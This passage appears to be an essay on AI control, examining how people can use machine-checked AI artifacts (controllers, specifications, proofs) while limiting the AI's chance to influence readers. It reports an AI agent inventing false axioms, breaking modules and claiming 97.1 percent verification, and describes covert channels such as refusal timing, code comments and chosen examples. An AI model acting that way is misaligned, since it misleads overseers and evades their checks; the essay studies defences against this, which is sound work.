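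Cryptographers face a similar problem when they can't trust the program that makes their digital signatures. A digital signature is a number showing that the owner of a secret key approved a message. In many systems, several signatures are valid for the same message, so the program can choose which one to produce.

*Subversion-Resilient Signatures* (Ateniese, Magri and Venturi, 2015) proves that if each message has exactly one valid signature for a given key, nobody can forge signatures even if somebody has tampered with the signing program, as long as the program's signatures keep passing the public check. A program that gives the same signature each time doesn't necessarily have this protection, because if other signatures would also pass, outsiders can't tell whether the program used the right one. Similarly, an AI company that sets its model to give repeatable outputs still needs a checker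 that rejects the alternatives.

Another approach allows many valid messages but takes the choice among them away from the program. In *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls*, Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz (2015) place a machine between a computer that may be compromised and the outside world. The machine adds fresh randomness to outgoing messages to remove any information the computer might have hidden in them. It has none of the computer's secrets, and users can put several such machines in a row, only one of which needs to be honest. Dodis, Magri and colleagues (2025) have since applied the idea to secure messaging. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz also note that, thanks to earlier work, every statement with an efficiently checkable proof has a zero-knowledge proof that an intermediary can re-randomize. In principle, a company could re-randomize an AI's certificates this way before showing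 them to outsiders.

The firewall of Ateniese and colleagues checks each signature and replaces it with a random valid signature for the same message. If it receives an invalid signature, it must shut down permanently. They proved that a firewall that cannot shut down this way cannot protect signatures against arbitrary tampering while still passing valid ones.

The gatekeeper could use the same rule for refusals. An AI that has to submit a unique answer every day can send 365 bits a year by choosing each day whether to refuse. If the company stops using the AI after its first refusal, the AI can choose only which day to refuse, or never refuse, which gives 366 possible outcomes, or about 8.5 bits. But the company would also stop using an AI that honestly failed to find an answer.

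Replacing the AI's artifact with a randomly chosen correct one is harder for controllers than for signatures. A machine can draw a new gain between 0.125 and 1.875, and it can shuffle the neurons in a network. But to replace the network with a random one from all the good networks, it would have to find good networks itself, and the company needed the AI to do that.

### What a unique answer gives away

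Christiano saw that removing the genie's influence over the answer would not by itself make the answer safe. If almost every cure for cancer were also deadly to humanity, a cure that nobody had picked would probably be deadly too.

A unique answer can also reveal too much, as the two primes that secure the bank's website would. Suppose the operator of a national grid asks for the cheapest safe schedule for its power stations, and the problem is a linear program with exactly one best solution. Anyone who reads the schedule can work out which power lines will run at their limits. The dual solution that certifies the schedule reveals even more, because it gives a price for every limit, showing how much money a little more capacity would save. A trader could use those prices to bid against the operator, and a saboteur could use them to look for the lines whose loss would harm the grid most. The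 company can delete the dual solution after the check, but it has to send the schedule to the power stations.

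## What people must still read before they trust an artifact

Before a grid operator can ask for the cheapest safe schedule, somebody has to write down what "safe" means. For the battery, one line is enough. A national grid would need a long list of formulas about power lines, weather and demand, and an AI would probably draft most of it. This suggests an argument that the machine-only restriction leaves the information channel open even if nobody ever looks at a controller:

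1. A proof is only as good as the specification and world model behind it.
2. People therefore have to read the specification and world model before they rely on the proof.
3. AI systems increasingly draft both.
4. So people read AI-written material before any artifact runs.

The first step is hard to dispute. The second and third depend on how engineers organise the work.

### A correct check of an incomplete requirement

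Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, used an AI in the structural analysis of a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft's wing. The AI wrote a program that draws the spar. A machine ran the program, measured the resulting shape and accepted it only if it passed 23 checks. Tan had first tested this procedure on 32 cases, including deliberately altered versions of a reference design, and it gave the correct result for all of them. The AI's first program passed all 23 checks, but they covered only specific geometric properties, so Tan judged separately whether the shape suited the analysis and the purpose of the design.

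The stress criteria, which an AI helped draft and Tan approved before seeing any results, had a gap. They excluded a zone near the clamped end of the spar, where the simulation was likely to produce an unreliable peak. But the highest stress outside that zone appeared at the opposite end, where the load enters the spar, and the criteria did not account for this. When Tan refined the simulation's mesh, this stress rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals. That is about half of the 469 allowed for the material, so the spar would have passed a check against that limit alone. The criteria also required the stress to settle as the mesh became finer. Because it did not settle, the software withheld a pass and left the decision to Tan.

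Tan distinguishes a sound checker from a faithful specification. A checker is sound if it admits only artifacts that meet the written criteria, and engineers can sometimes prove this. A specification is faithful if it captures what people wanted, which in general nobody can prove when the original requirement is in ordinary language. If the official requirement is already formal, such as a published data format, engineers can use it as it stands and have nothing new to read.

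*AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how often AI-written specifications go wrong. In the study, AI models turned programming exercises into Lean files, each containing a program and two versions of its specification, one that describes correct answers and one that a computer can run on test cases. After the files had passed the tests and a review by other AI models, experts read 300 of them and found errors in 21. Attempts to prove the programs correct exposed only one more. In nine cases both versions of the specification contained the same misunderstanding, so a valid proof that they agreed could not reveal it.

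These were short exercises with clear descriptions. A specification for a power grid would be longer and its purpose less clear, so its error rate would probably be higher than 7 percent. The second step of the argument therefore seems right for most new specifications. Tests and AI reviewers catch many mistakes, but they miss some that a careful reader finds.

### Reading the statement and skipping the proof

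The most detailed account of this kind of reading is *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026), which describes a project in which one person, Hickey, directed five AI agents for five weeks. The agents produced a large body of formal mathematics, a verified compiler and a processor design that Hickey submitted for manufacture. Hickey left all proof review to Lean's checker, and no incorrect proof entered the record. The agents caught other kinds of errors in one another's work, such as claims with the wrong scope and badly formed statements.

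Hickey kept two jobs. The first was to say what the project should do, in ordinary prose, which the AI then attacked for gaps and contradictions before interviewing him about his intentions. The second was to check that each proven statement meant what he wanted. To help with this, the agents supplied a restatement of each specification in simpler terms, together with a proof that the original implies it:

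S ⇒ S′

Here S is the specification that the AI proved and S′ is the version that Hickey read. S′ can be weaker than S but never stronger. Suppose the AI has proved only that the battery stays in its safe range if disturbances are below 1 percent. The AI can't tell the reader that the battery always stays in its safe range, because the checker would reject the implication from the first claim to the second.

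But a weaker statement can leave out something important, because the AI still chooses what to mention. If S says that the charge stays between 10 and 90 percent, the AI may restate it as "the charge never exceeds 90 percent". This is true, but it leaves out the lower limit.

The restatements for the compiler, the processor and the software between them came to 1,884 lines, compared with about 20,300 lines of other Lean code. If a line averages 40 characters, the restatements contain as much text as 770 sentences like the one about rack seven. The AI couldn't write whatever it liked in them, because each line had to follow from a proven specification. But Hickey also questioned the agents daily, asking them to justify an assumption or try a different one. A machine checked the evidence in their answers, but Hickey was still talking with an AI about what to believe.

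Hickey was one expert in formal methods working alone, and the chip did not yet exist when he wrote. His project shows that a skilled person can supervise a great deal of verified work without reading proofs. He didn't test whether that person is then safe from influence.

### AI drafts more of the statement

The third step of the argument describes a goal of ARIA's programme. In the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that as verification grows, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must audit carefully. She also wants tools that let teams of people and AI systems write specifications and world models together, and tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. If an AI selects the edge cases, it also influences which ones the auditors consider.

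Tan's wing spar analysis shows how much AI writing can accompany a single machine-checked artifact. In one of its 17 steps, the machine gate decided whether to admit the AI's program. Six steps used conventional software and no AI. In the other ten, a person made the decision with an AI's draft or advice available. This arrangement may be sensible for an aircraft part, but it is very far from the machine-only restriction.

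### When people write the specification

People could write the specification themselves. Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, tested something close to this with CryptoProver, a system that works on existing cryptographic code and may not change it. People supply a library of trusted mathematical facts and the contracts, which state what each public function promises to its callers. An AI agent writes everything in between, including the intermediate specifications and all the proofs. Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, checks the result.

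People don't have to read the intermediate specifications, even if an AI agent drafts hundreds of them, as long as the top-level specification is their own. If the agent replaces a useful intermediate specification with a trivial one, that step becomes easy to prove, but the agent can no longer prove the contract that depends on it. So the third step of the argument can be true without the fourth following.

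In an early version of the system, the prompt told the agent not to break other parts of the library and not to invent axioms, which are statements that the verifier accepts without proof. Software enforced only a third rule, that the specification must not change, and the agent never broke that one. After 451 rounds of work, the agent reported that it had verified 97.1 percent of the library. A manual audit found 11 supposed proofs that rested on invented axioms, ten of them false in some cases, and five more that broke neighbouring modules. One axiom declared that any bytes were the correct compressed form of any point on a curve. This is like adding the axiom "the charge never leaves the safe range" and then proving the battery safe.

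Sun and colleagues responded with eight mechanical gates, which reject, for example, new axioms, changed specifications, edits to the checking tools and proofs copied from the project's history. With the gates in place, CryptoProver verified Curve25519-dalek, a library used in the messaging app Signal, in 11.4 hours for $467. All 48 axioms in the final version had been there at the start. The same AI model without the gates and supporting tools stopped after 7.4 hours with a report that the work was finished, but seven errors remained. Three of the original developers had needed five months, though the comparison is uneven because CryptoProver started with the contracts and trusted facts already written.

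This is good evidence that people can control the specification and leave the rest unread. The main doubt is whether it carries over to other fields. Both libraries in the study implement well-understood algorithms, and for the second, the team could formalize a published internet standard, whereas no standard lists the risks that a town will accept from its power grid. The proofs also don't show that the contracts specify the right requirements, and they don't cover how long the code takes to run, which attackers can sometimes use to discover a secret key. Sun and colleagues describe writing the requirements as the last major human task and expect AI assistance to reduce it.

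### Weaker drafters and second opinions

People who want help with the specification can get it from a weaker model, as Dalrymple's original plan for two tiers of models proposed. A weaker model may not be much worse at this task. Wang and colleagues trained a fairly small model (27 billion parameters) to write Lean specifications. Before training, at least one of its four attempts was acceptable on 14 percent of the test exercises. After training, the figure was 84 percent, higher than for any frontier model they tested. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that verification software accepted stronger models' specifications more often, but that these specifications were not correspondingly better at capturing the requirements.

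So a company may not need its most capable system for drafting. But the small model was trained on examples that two frontier models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, helped produce. If the company wants to keep a powerful model's influence away from its engineers, it also has to check which models helped produce the weaker model's training data.

Independent teams can also restate the specification, but if the teams consist of AI systems, their agreement is weak evidence. Tan cites research on more than 350 language models that found substantially correlated errors, even between models from different companies, and especially among the more accurate ones. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), an expert checked 30 edits that an automated system had made to a specification and found that five introduced incorrect claims. A second reviewer checked 50 pairs of questions that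 the system had marked as equivalent and found that two differed in scope.

Human teams could use an AI's draft specification without reading it. Suppose the engineers write that a battery's charge must stay between 10 and 90 percent, and the AI separately writes only that it must not exceed 90. For formulas this simple, a machine can check whether the two are equivalent. If they aren't, it can show the engineers the lowest whole-number percentage that only one version allows, which here is zero. The engineers then check their own version. They read nothing the AI wrote, but its draft still directs their attention and could do so misleadingly. This method only works if people can write a complete specification without help, which is realistic for a battery but much harder for a grid.

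### What the checker ignores

People who do open an artifact will find some content that the checker has tested and some that it hasn't. Suppose the AI writes a correct battery controller and adds the sentence about the alarm on rack seven as a comment in the code. Comments don't affect what a program does, so the checker accepts the controller, and the next engineer who opens the file sees the sentence.

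A machine can remove much of this before anyone looks. The table goes through the parts of the battery's controller.

| Part | What the checker requires | What a machine can do before people read it |
|---|---|---|
| Covering note | Nothing | Discard it |
| Comments | Nothing | Delete them |
| Names of variables and functions | Consistent use | Replace them with neutral names |
| Layout and order of independent definitions | Almost nothing | Reformat and sort |
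| Division into smaller functions | The same overall behaviour | Merge some of them |
| Proof | Validity | Delete it after the check |
| Gain | A value from 0.125 to 1.875 | Round it, but not remove it |

Names need particular care because readers rely on them. If the AI calls a number "manufacturer_limit", an engineer will probably assume that the manufacturer set it, but the checker doesn't verify this. The company can replace such names with letters, which brings the artifact much closer to the canonical form described earlier, but "c ≤ 0.9" is harder to review than "charge ≤ 0.9". A reasonable compromise is a dictionary written by people, in which the quantities that the engineers have defined keep their names and everything the AI has added gets a letter.

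Some of the free content lies in the structure and is harder to remove. CryptoProver's agent wrote 196 proof functions for Curve25519-dalek, and 108 of them had no counterpart among the 235 in the human version. Both versions had the same contracts, so the contracts left the agent a lot of freedom in how it divided up the work. Nobody needs to read those proof functions, and the company can delete them once the verifier has accepted them, but it has to keep the structure of a program that it wants to run.

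The next stage of production sometimes removes content from an artifact. The check on the wing spar measured only its shape, so the code that drew it could contain things that had no effect on the result, and Tan found unnecessary branches in it. A company that keeps only the shape can discard the code. When Hickey's processor design became a physical layout, only 13 percent of its logic cells kept a name that showed where they came from. Ammann's thesis proposes storing programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects instead of text files, which would make text formatting irrelevant. But the same system would keep dead ends and earlier branches as a record of the work, which would give an auditor more AI-written material to review.

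Prose can't be cleaned in this way, because changing its wording changes its content. Hickey mentions that his own paper may carry watermarks, which are imperceptible patterns that the AI model's developer puts into generated text. These marks are harmless and identify AI writing, but they show that ordinary sentences can carry information that readers don't notice. A company that wants a narrow channel should therefore drop explanations instead of editing them.

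### How much people actually read

The argument assumes that people read what they need to. Nobody seems to have measured how often they review AI-written specifications, but there are several measurements for ordinary code.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests, or proposed changes, that AI agents submitted to software projects on GitHub. About 61 percent had no recorded review, and another 23 percent had reviews only from other AI agents. A person left a recorded review on the remaining 16 percent.

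The apparent drop in human oversight is smaller within projects that received changes from both people and AI agents. In those projects, a person reviewed about 30 percent of the AI changes and 31 percent of the human ones. But about a quarter of the human comments on AI changes were instructions to an AI tool, compared with fewer than 2 percent of those on human changes. These counts could understate or overstate human review, since people may read code without leaving a comment, and a comment that says only "thanks" counts as a review.

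Developers also seem to choose which AI-written changes to read. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), projects that sometimes skip review did so for 69 percent of the tests that AI agents wrote but only 25 percent of the agents' bug fixes. For changes by people, the figures ranged from 8 to 14 percent. When people review AI code, they may spend longer on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8 percent more rounds than human code.

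Hickey's records give a rough idea of the limits on human review of verified work. In just under five days, the agents added 56,951 lines of Lean while Hickey was present for about 37 hours. To read all of it in that time, he would have had to read 25 lines a minute and do nothing else. An earlier count put his time at 44 hours because the logs had recorded one agent's instructions to the others as human input. A company that relies on logs to show that somebody reviewed a specification could make the same mistake.

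Reading doesn't guarantee understanding, either. In a blind study for *SpecSyn* (2026), student programmers rated AI-written specifications about as highly as the reference versions. The AI's versions may have been just as good, or the students may not have seen the difference. Tan also cites an experiment in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether or not they were correct.

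### The price of not reading

An artifact that nobody reads conveys less to people, but errors in its specification go unnoticed. If Wang and colleagues had skipped the expert review, 21 of the 300 exercises would have kept their errors, except any that the later proofs revealed. Without reading, Sun and colleagues would have believed that their early system had verified 97.1 percent of the library. In both cases the machines had reported success, and people found the problem by reading.

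Sun and colleagues probably found the best way to ease this trade-off. They read the agent's work closely once, identified how it had gone wrong and wrote gates against those failures, so later runs needed much less reading. The gates catch only the kinds of failure that somebody has thought of, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might find another. A company could keep reading a small random sample to look for new kinds, though each reading would reopen the channel a little.

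Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, points out that AI systems now produce work faster than reviewers can absorb it, and that people can easily accept a fluent explanation in place of evidence. Since nobody will understand everything, he asks organisations to record what they do and don't understand, what they are assuming, and who is responsible for the rest. For the battery, they might record that two engineers wrote the 10 and 90 percent limits, that nobody has read the controller, and that a named manager accepted this. This record doesn't make the controller safer, but people can use it to decide where to look first after a fault.

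The company could also try to keep the people who read AI-written material from acting on it, for instance by giving the auditors no access to the substations. This would work for the sentence about rack seven, because an auditor who can't silence the alarm can at worst repeat the claim to somebody who can. It works less well for the specification, because whoever approves it has to read it and decides what the machines will treat as safe. An AI that wanted to influence one person in the company would gain most by choosing that reader.

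## How people learn from artifacts and reuse them

After an engineer approves the specification for a controller, operators watch the controller run for years. Others may read its code or write a plain-language account of how it works, and a company with another battery may copy it. How much these people learn varies widely, and the best data on what people learn from watching come from a board game.

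### Watching a superhuman player

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Professional players could study its moves but had to guess at the plans behind them. That changed in October 2017 with the release of Leela Zero, an open-source program that players could run themselves. It showed the candidate moves in a position, the estimated chance of winning after each, and how the game would probably continue.

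Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, used the 19 months between these events to separate what players learned from AI moves from what they learned from AI reasoning. They collected 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020 and had Leela Zero choose its own move in each position. For every move they calculated

gap = win probability after Leela Zero's move − win probability after the player's move

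The average gap was 3.52 percentage points. It barely changed after AlphaGo's victory. It shrank markedly after the release of Leela Zero, but only over each player's first 50 moves in a game.

South Korean men have to serve 18 to 24 months in the military, where players had little access to Go programs. The gap stayed roughly flat for players in the military and fell for the others. This supports the idea that the programs caused the improvement, but the soldiers could also play in at most one tournament a month, so they may have fallen behind for lack of practice. Players also learned from Leela Zero, the same program the study used to judge their play, so a player who picked up its preferences would score well even if those preferences weren't the best.

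These results support the machine-only restriction, which lets people see an AI's moves but withholds its explanations. Some of the world's best players learned very little from seeing only the moves for 19 months. However, the software planned for version 1 of the ARIA thesis would show reviewers sample trajectories of a controller, which resemble the continuations that Leela Zero displayed. If reviewers can also ask what the controller would do from any starting charge, they have much of what Go players had with Leela Zero.

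The players learned to do more than copy. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, using a different program, KataGo, to evaluate them. It covered only the first 60 moves of each game. The quality of play was fairly flat for 66 years and rose after 2016 and 2017.

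They also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before. Before superhuman AI, these moves had on average a 0.61 percentage point lower chance of winning than other moves. Afterwards the gap was only about 0.09 points, even though other moves had improved by 0.60 points.

Memorising the programs' usual moves can't fully explain the players' improvement. About 60 percent of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those improved as well. So did moves 21 to 50, although by move 21 about 99 percent of games had reached a sequence that was new to the records. The players apparently learned something general that they could apply in positions where they had never seen a program play. Similarly, an operator who understands one battery controller may run a different battery better, and a limit on the bits in each submission doesn't limit this transfer.

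*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in 749,190 moves. Players improved most in the early stages of the game, and their moves became more like the AI's. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studied professional matches from 2003 to 2021 and concluded that AI advanced knowledge while reducing diversity. Reduced diversity matters for controllers because an AI may pick one of several equally good habits at random, and everyone who learns from it may adopt the same one. If every battery operator in a country starts charging at four in the morning, they create a new peak in demand at that hour, even though each battery meets its own specification.

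### Learning from chosen examples

AlphaGo's games may have taught players little partly because nobody had selected the games for teaching. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) made such a selection for chess, using AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had learned the game by playing against itself.

The researchers searched the activity inside AlphaZero's neural network for patterns that corresponded to concepts, meaning ideas that motivate a series of moves. They kept a concept only if another AI agent could learn it from examples and it contained something missing from human games. They then turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles for four top grandmasters. In one position, most players would capture with a rook on the king's side, but AlphaZero moves its queen to regroup the pieces on the other side of the board.

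After seeing AlphaZero's moves, the four grandmasters were better at finding the moves that fitted these concepts. The sample is small, and practice could explain part of the improvement between the first test and the last. Still, the grandmasters worked out the concepts from positions and moves, without the researchers putting them into words.

Selecting the examples required access to AlphaZero's internals, so this is a much stronger form of teaching than letting people watch games. It suggests that the person or program choosing the examples has considerable influence over what people learn. If an AI chooses the sample trajectories for a battery controller, it could choose ones that teach reviewers something or mislead them. The company can avoid this by having a separate machine draw the starting conditions at random.

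### Opening a proof to find out why it works

Suppose we have 100 different positive whole numbers and an interval on the number line twice as long as the largest number. The task is to pair as many of the numbers as possible with one of their own multiples inside the interval, without using any multiple twice. Paul Erdős and János Surányi proved in 1959 that at least 10 pairs are always possible. Erdős and John Selfridge later showed that for some choices of numbers and interval, at most 20 pairs are possible. The true minimum remained an open question, Erdős Problem #650.

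Van Doorn, Li and Tang (2026), in *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples*, settled it with the help of two AI systems. For m numbers, the guaranteed number of pairs is

f(m) = min(m, ⌈2√m⌉)

where the half-brackets mean rounding up, so for 100 numbers the answer is 20. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro drafted the proof, and Aristotle, a system for formal mathematics by the company Harmonic, turned it into a Lean proof. Only after Lean had accepted the proof did the mathematicians find a mistake in the draft. They were worried and confused, since the formal proof was supposed to follow it. So they translated the Lean file back into ordinary mathematics and found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty step with one that worked.

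The step is short enough to describe. The proof cuts the interval in half and assigns each number a pair of its multiples, one from each half. No two numbers may get the same pair. If the lower half contains p of the multiples and the upper half contains q, there are only p × q possible pairs. For 100 numbers this means

p × q ≥ 100, and therefore p + q ≥ 20

The proof can usually assign a number *a* two neighbouring multiples of *a*, which differ by exactly *a*, so the pair identifies the number. In one special case, the proof has already used the midpoint of the interval, so any number that divides the midpoint needs a different pair. GPT-5.4 Pro's rule gave some numbers the same pair. Aristotle's rule takes multiples on both sides of the midpoint, at a distance of either *a* or 2*a* depending on a divisibility test, and never repeats a pair.

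Van Doorn and his co-authors used Aristotle's rule in their paper, so they learned a mathematical idea from an artifact that a machine had already checked. With only a verdict of 1, they would have known that the theorem was true but been just as confused about the draft. Engineers would have a similar reason to inspect a controller that passes the check when they had calculated that it should fail.

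The company couldn't have hidden this idea by cleaning the file, because the idea was a step in the argument and the checker had to test that step. The Lean file, with 1,116 lines and 42 lemmas, is short enough for skilled readers to find it.

### Translating a proof into prose

People who want the idea behind a proof without reading Lean need somebody to explain it in ordinary language. Sothanaphan (2026) did this in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* for what the paper calls the first Erdős problem regarded as fully solved by AI without human help.

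The problem asks how large a + b − n can be when

a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!

Here a! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to a, and a and b must both be smaller than n by at least a fixed fraction of n. On 6 January 2026 Aristotle produced a Lean proof, based on an argument by GPT-5.2 Pro, that a + b − n can grow in proportion to the logarithm of n for infinitely many solutions. Sothanaphan points out that a formal proof increases confidence in the result but may be hard to understand, and readers wanted to know how new or complex the argument was.

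The written version explains that the proof counts carries, as in school addition. When a number m is added to itself in a prime base (2, 3, 5 and so on), more carries mean that a certain product is divisible by a higher power of that prime. A counting argument shows that some m produces enough carries for every relevant prime at once.

People could then apply this idea to other problems. AI systems solved #729 and #401, two problems related to #728, on 10 and 11 January, and people then noticed that modified versions of the #728 argument would solve them too. Sothanaphan extracted a general theorem that covers all three. The mathematician Carl Pomerance extended his earlier work to get similar and in places slightly stronger results.

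The restriction would have applied only to the Lean file. ChatGPT wrote a large fraction of the prose, which came afterwards. Sothanaphan checked everything by hand, to about the standard he would apply to his own journal submission, and rewrote parts of it. This seems a sensible way to write mathematics, but an AI was again writing text for people to read. Lean had checked the formal proof but not the prose about it. Similarly, a translator working on a battery controller could insert the sentence about the alarm on rack seven without invalidating the controller's certificate.

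People can instead write the translation themselves. The published proof of #650 also started from an AI's work, but according to van Doorn and colleagues, people wrote the entire final text. They cut the original proofs to about half their length, which shows that the translation took real work. A company that can't afford this could use a weaker AI model as the translator, but that has the same problems as using one to draft specifications.

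AI companies currently do nearly the opposite of what the restriction requires. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Quartz (2026) reported that the company released a 249-page manuscript and complete Lean proofs. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people prepared the manuscripts with the model that had found the arguments. The model wrote the Lean proofs afterwards. OpenAI also published the model's narration of its thinking for each solution.

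OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the company's AI-generated disproof of another Erdős conjecture, published in May, has already inspired further work. If OpenAI had published only ten verdicts, people would have had much less to build on.

### Copying a controller to another battery

People can also reuse an artifact without understanding it. Suppose the AI supplied a controller with a gain of 0.2 for the company's 100 MWh battery:

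u = −0.2(x − 0.5)

The certificate assumes that disturbances never exceed 5 percent of capacity, or 5 MWh, in a two-hour step. Under that assumption, a battery that starts half full stays between 25 and 75 percent full. After a year without trouble, the company buys a 40 MWh battery for the same town and installs the same controller.

The town's demand still varies by up to 5 MWh, but this is now 12.5 percent of capacity. If the disturbance pushes upwards as hard as it can from half charge, the charge at the end of each step is

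62.5%, 72.5%, 80.5%, 86.9%, 92.0%

The battery exceeds its 90 percent limit within ten hours. The old certificate contains no error, but its assumption about disturbances doesn't hold at the new site. A year of safe operation at the first site made the controller look safer than it was, because the disturbances there could never have pushed the battery near its limits.

Some of the other gains would have survived the move. A controller with gain k keeps the charge in the safe range if the largest disturbance, D, satisfies

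D ≤ 0.4(1 − |1 − k|)

The table gives the largest disturbance that each gain can handle and the smallest battery for which 5 MWh stays within that limit.

| Gain | Largest disturbance, as a share of capacity | Smallest battery that stays in its safe range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 5% | 100 MWh |
| 0.2 | 8% | 62.5 MWh |
| 0.5 | 20% | 25 MWh |
| 1 | 40% | 12.5 MWh |
| 1.8 | 8% | 62.5 MWh |

All five pass the original check. The company asked only for a controller that could handle 5 percent, so the AI also determined, deliberately or not, how well the controller would work in a place nobody had asked about.

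The simplest protection is to run the checker again with the new site's world model. For a gain of 0.2, it calculates 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.125 = 0.445, which is more than 0.4, so it rejects the controller. A runtime monitor would also help if the company copied it and the backup controller along with the main one.

But people who copy code often take only the part they want. The main controller is one line, and its assumptions are in a separate file. A competitor who reconstructs the controller by watching the battery gets no certificate or monitor. The company can reduce the risk from partial copying by making the battery's computer reject any controller without a certificate for that site, but it can't control what competitors install.

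A company may also use an artifact to train another AI system instead of running it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on other models' outputs can acquire traits that are not visible in those outputs.

### Keeping the artifact secret

The company could try to prevent all of this by letting nobody see the controller's file. The Korean players provide some evidence that this can work. Those without access to Leela Zero's analysis barely improved, even though the program was freely available outside the army.

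Secrecy hides the code and any ideas in it, but the operators still see the battery's charge. Suppose they know the general form of the controller but not its gain, which is 0.5, and they record the charge every two hours. If the disturbances are independent and average out to zero, the standard error of their estimate after n steps is about

√(0.75/n)

After 30 days they have 360 measurements and know the gain to within about 0.09 with 95 percent confidence, which is enough to tell which of the seven rounded gains the AI submitted. After a year they know it to within about 0.03. A large neural network would be much harder to reconstruct this way. Go is also too complicated for people to infer a program's whole strategy from its games. So secrecy protects complicated controllers better than simple ones, but engineers most need to examine the complicated ones.

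Secrecy prevents regulators, insurers and independent researchers from looking for mistakes that the specification missed. They can still watch for excessive wear on the battery, but a fault that appears only in a rare combination of weather and demand may not show up for years.

### Reviewing what leaves the laboratory

In version 1 of the ARIA thesis, Dalrymple wanted the modelling tools and proof checker developed in public as open-source code. The machine-learning work would take place in a secure environment, with strict non-disclosure agreements and rules about devices, to protect the models' weights (the numbers that training produces) and even most concrete ideas for algorithms. He expected most inventions from this work to remain trade secrets, although he allowed patents.

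A diverse board would have to weigh the benefits against the risks before the machine-learning group could publish algorithms, models or code, or give outsiders access to its systems. Published ideas can't be taken back, and Dalrymple wanted the review because he thought successful work would make AI accidents less likely but misuse much easier.

These rules did not cover the finished controllers, which the businesses that built them could treat as ordinary commercial property. The thesis's rules therefore protected the method of making controllers much more closely than the controllers themselves. That is reasonable if a controller for one grid reveals little about how to train others, but it does little to stop people from learning from the controller itself.

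ARIA repeated the requirement for a secure environment in a later funding call for the machine-learning work. Version 2 of the thesis has no separate machine-learning area for the requirement to cover.

A review board can keep a plainly dangerous design from spreading by refusing to release it. It has more trouble with artifacts that look harmless but contain a widely useful idea. A board reviewing the proof of #728 on 6 January would have seen a result about factorials. To judge what readers could do with the proof, the board would have needed to foresee that the argument also covers two other problems. People noticed this only after AI systems had solved those problems. The board's members would also have had to read the proof or someone's summary of it, so the review creates another group of readers whom the AI could influence.

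The rule also prevents outside researchers from examining the training method, though they might still be able to check its products. Dalrymple suggested that organisations that don't trust one another could use zero-knowledge proofs to verify that a system meets its specification, although this would take substantial computing power. Such a check would confirm the proof but wouldn't show whether the secret method tends to exploit gaps in specifications.

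### Encrypted controllers

Cryptography can hide a controller from the computer that runs it. Some encryption schemes let a computer multiply two numbers while both remain encrypted. If E(a) is the encrypted form of a, then

E(a) × E(b) = E(a × b)

The battery's meter sends the encrypted value of 0.5 − x to a data centre. A computer there stores the encrypted gain, multiplies the two and returns the encrypted order. Only the hardware at the battery has the key, so only it can read the order and set the power. The data centre's staff learn neither the battery's charge nor the gain. Controllers more complicated than a single multiplication need more powerful encryption schemes, which are usually much slower.

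The battery itself can't run on an encrypted order. At a charge of 0.8, suppose it discharges by 0.15 before any disturbance. Anyone at the site who can see the order works out the gain with one division:

k = 0.15 / (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.5

Encrypted control therefore protects the company from its data centre but does very little to protect the operators from the AI. It also makes auditing harder. Investigators who collect the data centre's records after a fault find only encrypted numbers. The runtime monitor has to read the charge and the order unencrypted, so engineers have to put it at the battery. The checker has to examine the controller before encryption, or the company needs a proof that the encrypted gain is the one that passed the check.

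### Scrambled programs

Program obfuscation rewrites a program so that it still works but people can't understand it. Ideally, someone with the obfuscated program could learn nothing except what they could learn by running it. In 2001, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for every program.

They also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two programs of the same size always give the same answers, nobody with realistic computing power can tell their scrambled versions apart. This property is attractive for the machine-only restriction because it provides much of the benefit of a canonical form without any conversion. If a machine under the company's control pads each equivalent version of a program to the same length and scrambles it with fresh randomness, readers can't tell which version the AI wrote. Cryptographers have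 found ways to build such schemes, but these schemes have been far too slow for ordinary programs.

Obfuscation doesn't hide differences in behaviour, and a person who steals the scrambled program can test it on as many inputs as they like. They can learn more this way than by watching the battery, which goes through only 12 steps a day. The Go players had a similar advantage with Leela Zero, because they could analyse positions that had never come up in a real game.

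Engineers can still test a scrambled controller, but they can't read it. Suppose the AI adds a rule that discharges the battery to 15 percent whenever the meter gives one of its 65,536 possible readings. The charge stays within the safe range, so the checker accepts the rule. An engineer who reads the original code might notice the rule at once. Testing the scrambled version at 1,000 random readings gives a 1.5 percent chance of finding it.

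To investigate such a fault, the company would have to keep a readable copy of the controller in a safe, with a record linking it to the scrambled version. Engineers would then read what the AI wrote, probably under pressure to get the battery running again.

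## Which useful work fits the restriction

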